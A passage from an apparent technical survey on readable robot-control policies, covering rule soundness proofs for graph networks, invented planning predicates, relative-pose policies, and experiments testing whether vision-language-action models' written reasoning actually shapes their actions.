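Readable rules also become harder to learn as tasks grow. In *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021), policies that never had to converge on definite rules did well on Blocksworld, but those that had converged on rules for a few blocks were hard to train further on more blocks. The researchers eventually obtained a good readable policy by training it to imitate a working one. It needed four stacked modules of depth eight, which a person could read in principle, though probably not quickly.

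### Proving rules about a graph network

Researchers can also train a graph network in the usual way and then prove that particular rules hold for it. A rule is sound for a network if the network predicts everything that the rule derives, on every possible input. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything that the network predicts. Both requirements are much stronger than agreement on test scenes. The clear-block rule in the previous section matched the invented policy on all 21 choices, but the scene with a tower of seven would show that the rule is unsound.

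*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala et al., 2023) identifies a class of networks for which such proofs are possible. These networks have no negative weights and combine messages by taking a maximum or a sum, so adding a fact to the input can never lower an output. To check the rule "if x is on y and y is red, then x is movable", the experimenter builds an input that contains only on(a, b) and red(b), and runs the network. If the network predicts movable(a), it will also predict this in every larger scene that contains those two facts. A full check repeats this for the case where both variables stand for the same object.

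A network whose outputs can only rise as facts are added is poorly suited to stacking. A robot may pick up the red block only if nothing is on it, so adding the fact on(yellow, red) has to reverse a decision to pick it up. The network can't learn this from on(x, y) alone. A program would have to supply clear(x), meaning that nothing is on x, as it supplied top(X) to Jiang and Luo's policy.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, measured how removing negative weights affects the accuracy of graph neural networks that average their messages. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.6% on data generated partly by rules containing "not", and from 97.1% to 91.5% on a dataset about universities. But it rose on all three standard benchmarks, in one case from 75.2% to 93.4%.

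Averaging imposes a further limit. Morris and Horrocks proved that if "x rests on something red" is enough for a network that uses averaging to make a prediction, then "x rests on something" is also enough. This is because x could be linked to one red object and a million others, and the red one would barely change the average. Rules without "not" therefore can't depend on what a neighbour is like, so they can't express most interesting facts about a scene.

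The proofs also revealed mistakes that were not apparent from the network's accuracy. Under one sound rule, everything is a publication. Publications had no incoming links in the training data, and the network had learned to label any node without incoming links as a publication.

Ordinary networks may have no sound rules. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained networks without the restriction, some of which reached near-perfect accuracy. They proved that every rule without "not" was unsound for all of these networks, because adding enough facts of the right kind could always overturn a prediction. Setting small weights to zero during training produced more sound rules but lower accuracy.

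All these networks take relations as input and predict missing facts in databases. Lin and colleagues' stacking policy takes coordinates as input and can have negative weights, so the guarantees don't cover it.

### Predicates invented for planning

*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) learns the predicates a planner needs from 50 to 200 demonstrations, so people don't have to write them. A good set of predicates makes planning fast and successful. Testing this directly for every candidate set would be slow, so the method uses the demonstrations to estimate how long planning would take. It then learns operators, which state what an action requires and what it changes, and samplers, which propose details such as where to grip a block.

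Suppose yellow is on blue and the goal is to hold blue. The planner works roughly as follows:

1. It searches the operators for a sequence that reaches the goal, such as lifting yellow, putting it down, and lifting blue.
2. A sampler proposes a grasp or a placement for each action.
3. Classifiers check whether the expected atoms hold after each action. If they don't, the planner tries another sample or another sequence.

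This approach solved new tasks in four simulated environments, where the tasks had different numbers of objects and needed longer plans than the demonstrations. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) extends the idea to predicates that change as the robot acts, and notes that planning can be intractably slow without these predicates. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) adds a language model to the search for candidate predicates, then selects a final set from them.

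In such a system, the predicates determine which object moves first, and the samplers determine exactly how it moves. If the classifier wrongly labels on(yellow, blue) false, the planner will send the gripper straight to blue.

But a predicate that people call "on" may not mean that one object rests on another. The training objective rewards useful plans, so it can't distinguish between two classifiers that lead to the same plans. Suppose the method invents P7(x, y), which is true when x overlaps y from overhead and the gap between them is less than 3 cm. In towers of 4 cm cubes, P7 holds for exactly the pairs that touch, and a person might reasonably rename it "on". In the earlier scene with a bridge, yellow is 2 cm above the blue slab without touching it. P7 is true there too, so the planner would move yellow first, although the robot could slide the slab out without doing so.

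Renaming P7 to "on" makes no difference to this planner. A name might matter more when a language model helps choose the predicates, because the usual meaning of "on" could influence the model's choices. Either way, an experimenter can test the classifier on minimal pairs, as with the labelling programs described earlier. This is much easier than looking for the same relation in a VLA's activations.

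### Motion relative to another object

Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOCI POLICY*, built a policy that predicts how one object should move relative to another. Let $T_{\text{src}}$ be the position and orientation of the object that moves, such as a wine bottle, and $T_{\text{tgt}}$ those of the reference object, such as a rack. The policy predicts a short series of relative poses

$$T_{\text{rel}} = T_{\text{tgt}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{src}}$$

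At run time, the robot estimates the rack's actual pose $\hat{T}_{\text{tgt}}$, and $\hat{T}_{\text{tgt}}T_{\text{rel}}$ gives the place where the bottle should go. If someone moves the rack 10 cm to the left, the target path shifts with it by the same amount. The formula determines where the arm goes, so the arm can't return to a memorized position regardless of the relative pose.

The policy learns only the part of a demonstration where the relative motion matters. An algorithm uses changes in the gripper's speed and rotation, and in the distance between the objects, to find where this part begins. A motion planner handles the rest of the movement. The network first predicts the final relative pose and then the steps that lead to it.

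The policy succeeded in 71% of trials on average across eight tasks from the simulated benchmark RLBench, after one demonstration per task. The best alternative in the comparison, 3D Diffuser Actor, reached 41% with five demonstrations and four cameras instead of one. But Fu and colleagues' system also used 3D models of the objects and their exact outlines in the image.

On 18 broader tasks, most failures came from estimating where the objects were:

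| Source of object poses | Easy to locate | Hard to locate | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the camera | 79.6% | 7.8% | 43.7% |
| Supplied by the simulator | 98.2% | 78.1% | 88.2% |

On a real arm, success on five tasks ranged from 53% to 80% after one demonstration each.

A relative pose is a geometric quantity that doesn't by itself determine whether one object is on another. If one cube's centre is 4 cm directly above another's, the upper cube rests on the lower one if both have 4 cm sides. If they have 2 cm sides, there is a 2 cm gap between them. The policy receives the objects' shapes, so it could learn this difference, but nothing in the design makes it represent "on" as the same relation in large and small stacks.

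People also tell the system which object moves and which one is the reference, so it doesn't have to work out which cup is second from the left or whether something is on top of the object it needs.

### Plans written in words

A VLA can instead write out a plan before each action, a method called embodied chain-of-thought. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to restate the task, list the steps, choose the current one and name a movement such as "move left". The model then writes down where the gripper and the objects are in the image.

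To make the training text, a program converted each recorded movement into a phrase, and Google's language model Gemini wrote a plan and reasons to match the phrases. The reasons therefore explain movements the demonstrator had already made. A policy can learn to write equally sensible reasons without using them to choose its movements.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested whether the text matters by replacing object names in DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes its reasoning before every ten movements. They used LIBERO-Goal, where one scene goes with ten tasks, and ran 600 episodes for each condition:

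| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points. Only the reasoning still named the right object, so the policy must have used it. But success was still 38.0 points below normal, and the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. The instruction evidently had a strong influence of its own, although some of the gap may come from the conflict between the two texts.

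Wrong reasoning did less harm where the scene revealed more of the task. In an earlier set of runs, replacing names lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. Replacing names also did more damage than any other change compared, including reversing direction words.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested spatial claims more directly in the same policy. They changed one kind of claim at a time and ran the same 100 episodes under each condition:

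| Reasoning that the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct description | 89% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| "Grasp" and "release" reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Reversing the spatial claims changed the gripper command in 24.2% of the affected action chunks, and gibberish changed it in 22.2%. The text therefore disturbed the movements, but its meaning had little effect on how they changed.

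These results conflict less than they appear to, because with only 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed a drop as large as the one Trinh and colleagues found outside LIBERO-Goal. Together, the experiments suggest that the policy uses the object names in its reasoning when it can't easily identify the task otherwise. Neither experiment provides evidence that the policy uses the spatial relations it writes down.

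Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the plan in the policy's text. After a stated intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved in the right direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the wrong direction 14.9% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining cases. The 9.0% probably understates how often the policy followed its plan, because the policy may output "grasp the bowl" while the robot is still reaching for it. This difference in timing less easily explains the movements in the wrong direction.

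Other policies depend more on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite a study that gave the policy GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. The policy completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. Karnik and colleagues corrected the reasoning of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 while it ran, and the collision rate on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

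### How information can bypass the named part

The main objection to readable designs is that the policy may have another way to get the information it needs. If $o$ is everything the policy observes, including the instruction, and $z$ is the text it writes, a reasoning policy usually has the form

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The action $a$ depends on $z$ and also directly on $o$. If the image and instruction are enough to predict the demonstrated action, training does little to make the policy use the text. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter ideal in which each line of reasoning depends only on the line before it, and the action only on the last line. The policy could then no longer bypass the text, but the last line would have to contain every detail of the movement, and a line like "Pick up yellow" doesn't include the yellow object's location.

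Information can also leak through the named values. Suppose a classifier for on(yellow, blue) trains together with the rest of a policy. It might output 0.90 when the tower is on the left of the table and 0.95 when it is on the right. A person would read both numbers as "true", but the policy could use the difference to decide which way to reach. Jiang and Luo avoid this because a hand-written program supplies their atoms. They suggest replacing that program with a neural network in future work, which could introduce the problem.

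Experimenters can test for a bypass by keeping the scene fixed and changing the named relation, as in the tests of written reasoning, or by keeping the relation fixed and changing the scene. For example, they could keep the text "yellow is on blue, so move yellow first" but swap yellow and red on the table. A robot that follows the text should find yellow in its new place and lift it. If it lifts red, which is now on blue, it has worked out the relation from the image. For numerical values, experimenters can round every confidence to 0 or 1 and check whether the robot still acts the same way.

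A policy whose decisions change when its written reasoning is changed may still be copying a single word. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests for this in robot navigation. It first shows that replacing the reasoning changes the decision, then replaces only direction words, such as "left" with "right", and leaves the description of the scene intact. If the robot turns right although the rest of the text still supports turning left, it is following the direction word rather than the rest of the reasoning.

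*Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts the policy's written reasoning short, forces it to act, and measures how much the action differs from the one it takes after the full reasoning. The difference was notably small when the policy wrote no reasoning at all. The paper suggests that the policy could still act without reasoning because it started from OpenVLA, which never needed any. A large difference would be ambiguous, because unfinished reasoning may simply confuse the policy.

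### The cost in performance and generality

Readable designs can learn from much less data, but they usually need more help from people or other software. Fu and colleagues compared their policy with two VLAs on six tasks from COLOSSEUM, a benchmark that changes lighting, textures, camera position and other conditions:

| Policy | Demonstrations per task | Normal conditions | All changes at once |
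|---|---|---|---|
| FOCI Policy | 1 | 58.9% | 25.3% |
| BridgeVLA | 100 | 96.5% | 20.1% |
| ActiveVLA | 100 | 96.9% | 21.4% |

The VLAs were far better than FOCI Policy under normal conditions and slightly worse under the most severe ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relative poses, because the amount of training data also differed. FOCI Policy is also less general. It assumes that objects are rigid, and its need for a distinct phase of interaction makes it poorly suited to tasks such as continuously pushing an object across a table.

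A VLA that writes out its reasoning keeps its generality and can perform better. Zawalski and colleagues used this method to raise OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on difficult real-world tasks without new robot demonstrations. However, the policy ran more slowly because it had to generate about 350 tokens for each action instead of seven.

Much of the gain may come from learning to write the text rather than from using it. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with reasoning in only some of its examples, then let it act without writing any. It succeeded on about 90% of trials on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90, about the same as the policy that wrote its full reasoning, and ran about three times as fast. On a real robot, full reasoning still gave the best results.
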